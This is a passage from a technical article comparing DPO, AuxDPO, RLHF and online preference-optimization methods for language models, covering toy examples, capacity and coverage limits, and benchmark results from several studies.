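AuxDPO also beat DPO in all six comparisons on pairs made from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. These comparisons measure ranking, which Chen and colleagues showed can improve while generated text gets worse. A test of generated answers is more convincing. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, it answered 46.6% correctly with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The experiments did not include RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO comes close to the solution it is designed to reach.

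### Does the example carry over to large networks?

The general theory describes a policy that stays near the reference model, which requires a high β. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the approximation error shrinks as β grows, but they don't say how high β must be for the error to be small enough in a language model. The three-response example does not depend on this approximation, because differences in its implicit rewards are exact multiples of θ. Lowering β makes the failure worse. With β = 1 and mostly A–C comparisons, DPO lowers B's probability to 0.090 and the average reward to 1.845, while RLHF raises the average reward to about 2.42.

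The single parameter is a bigger obstacle to generalizing. A dataset of 60,000 pairs contains 120,000 responses, while a language model can have 8 billion weights. If the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities are linearly independent, as one would expect with so many weights, small changes to the weights can produce any combination of implicit rewards on those responses. DPO could then fit every training pair, and the counts could not force a reversal among them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise expect only a small gap between what such networks can express and what the theory requires in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*.

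When the gradients are linearly independent, only offsets of zero satisfy AuxDPO's rule exactly, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. The implementation for large models uses a soft penalty and keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero, so its gains under full training may have another cause. For instance, the offsets could absorb labels that the policy would otherwise memorize.

A model is more likely to lack the capacity to represent the reward when a developer trains only a small adapter or a few layers. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of trainable layers from 25% to 100%, and also tried training only the last layer or a very small adapter inside it. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable weights, but improved little once 75% of the layers were trainable. AuxDPO did much better than DPO in the two smallest settings, though it often did better with all weights trainable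 too.

To check for this problem, one can repeat a short DPO run with a larger adapter, then repeat the original run with a different mix of comparisons. If the larger adapter improves sampled responses and the small one's results change a lot with the mix, limited capacity is a likely cause. If the larger adapter's results also change a lot with the mix, gaps in the data are more likely.

Yang and colleagues propose a further condition for DPO to match RLHF, that the RLHF-optimal policy ranks every preferred response above the rejected one. The KL penalty can leave a rejected response ranked higher with either method, so this condition is more about how good the optimal policy is than about how the methods differ.

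### When the reward model is the weaker part

RLHF trains a reward model and a policy, and either can be too limited. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) work out whether RLHF or DPO does better with unlimited data in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimal distribution | Result |
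|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Equal if both models can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

Their proofs use the same kind of policy as the example above, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, but the true rewards are now 1, 1 and 0. When all pairs are compared equally often, the pull toward A cancels the pull toward B, so DPO leaves the policy at θ = 0 and the worst response, C, keeps its probability of one third. RLHF can lower C's probability by favoring either A or B, and with β = 0.1 it reduces it to less than 0.01%. With β above 1/3, the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward and RLHF leaves the policy unchanged too, so this failure would not show up in an analysis restricted to high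 β.

Moving the restriction from the policy to the reward model reverses the result. Suppose the reward model has to score C halfway between A and B. The best fit then gives all three the same score, so RLHF leaves the reference model unchanged, while an unrestricted DPO policy learns to avoid C.

When only the policy is limited in what it can represent, collecting new responses during training does not necessarily help DPO. Shi and colleagues give a numerical example in which online DPO ends at the same poor policy as ordinary DPO. But when the reward model and the policy have the same limits, online DPO can outperform RLHF because the new comparisons use responses from the current policy.

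Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores finished responses. A policy has to choose each token according to how the response might continue. Suppose that, after a certain first token, the reference model finishes with a response worth 1 in 10% of cases and a response worth 0 otherwise. The reward model only has to learn the values 1 and 0. The policy's target for the first token is

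β · log( 0.1 · e^(1/β) + 0.9 )

This equals 0.16 with β = 1 and 0.77 with β = 0.1, so the target depends on β and the reference model's output probabilities as well as on the reward.

The more complicated target can also take more data to learn. In a two-token task where only k of d features affect the part of the reward still to be learned, Shi and colleagues prove that the reward model's error is at most about √(k log d / n) after n comparisons, while DPO's is at least about d/n. Ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.03 and 0.10 when d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000. With the same d and k, the bounds no longer show which method is better beyond about a million comparisons. To achieve its bound, the reward model needs a training method that exploits the small number of relevant features, which ordinary reward modeling does not do.

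Their small-scale experiments agree with the theory. They used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF with the true reward did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model to its last block and output layer. With 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, especially with little data. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that explicit preference models classify newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit one.

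### Responses that the data does not cover

A policy with enough capacity can still fail on responses that nobody compared. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *The Importance of Online Data* using coverage, which measures how much more probable a response can become under the policy than under the distribution that supplied the data.

Suppose the reference model writes response A half the time, response B the other half, and never response C. A and B are equally good, and β = 0.1. If DPO sets the implicit rewards of A and B 0.01 too low, the probability of each falls from 50% to about 45%, and C receives the remaining 9.5%. The loss doesn't change because the two errors cancel, but the policy now sometimes writes C, which the reference model never does, so the KL divergence is infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, but the divergence can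 still become very large.

RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so it penalizes this drift. If all the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this gives a loose but finite limit of 20. RLHF's guarantee therefore requires good coverage only for policies within this distance of the reference model, while DPO's requires it for every policy. DPO's requirement cannot realistically be met with real text, because the data must allow for a response's probability increasing by a factor at least as large as the number of possible responses, which was about 10^113 for the 24-token continuations in the first section.

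Song and colleagues also prove that full coverage is enough for DPO, but their proof assumes that DPO has learned an accurate implicit reward, which requires a policy that can express one. The three-response example is consistent with this result because, although the reference model writes each response a third of the time and so provides full coverage, the one-parameter policy cannot express an accurate reward.

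Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the existing pairs and adds a KL penalty on new, unlabeled samples from the policy. It is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same abbreviation. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, the hybrid method raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5%, still below published results for PPO, and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It requires generating text during training but no reward model.

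### Controlled comparisons with online methods

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, found both the strength and the weakness of fixed data when they compared DPO with RLHF on Anthropic's dialogue data. At a low KL divergence from the reference model, DPO won more comparisons than RLHF, which used GRPO for its second stage. As training continued, DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but its win rate peaked and then fell. RLHF's win rate did not fall within the range tested.

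On math problems, the gap between DPO and online methods varies with the benchmark and model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with the same software and settings. With 1.5 billion parameters, an online method based on GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, while DPO scored 49.1%. On the harder MATH benchmark, all five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of each other. With 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead on GSM8K. Li did not run the online method on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models.

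*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports GSM8K scores of 94.2% after DPO and 93.7% after online GRPO. The model scored 94.0% before training, so the test left little room for a difference between the two methods. On 30 competition problems, the GRPO-trained model solved six and the DPO-trained model solved four.

The most informative comparison, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the data's age. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on responses from the starting model, from a copy of the policy updated at intervals, or from the current policy. They also trained with GRPO, and they trained separate models for math and chat. For both methods, an automatic checker labeled the math answers and a reward model scored the chat responses.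 GPT-4 judged the two chat benchmarks.

| Training | Math500, % | AlpacaEval 2, % | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| DPO, responses from the starting model | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, current policy | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, current policy | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

With GPT-4o as judge, GRPO led online DPO on Arena-Hard by 54.3 to 50.4, so neither loss was consistently better. Using fresh responses mattered much more than the choice of loss. Shi and colleagues' theory suggests that online DPO could have remained behind GRPO if the policy's capacity had been the main limit, but it caught up.

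On Math500, updating the generator only once every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as fully online training. A developer who has a reliable checker or reward model can therefore keep the DPO loss and regenerate the pairs periodically. Between updates, the system can generate responses in parallel.
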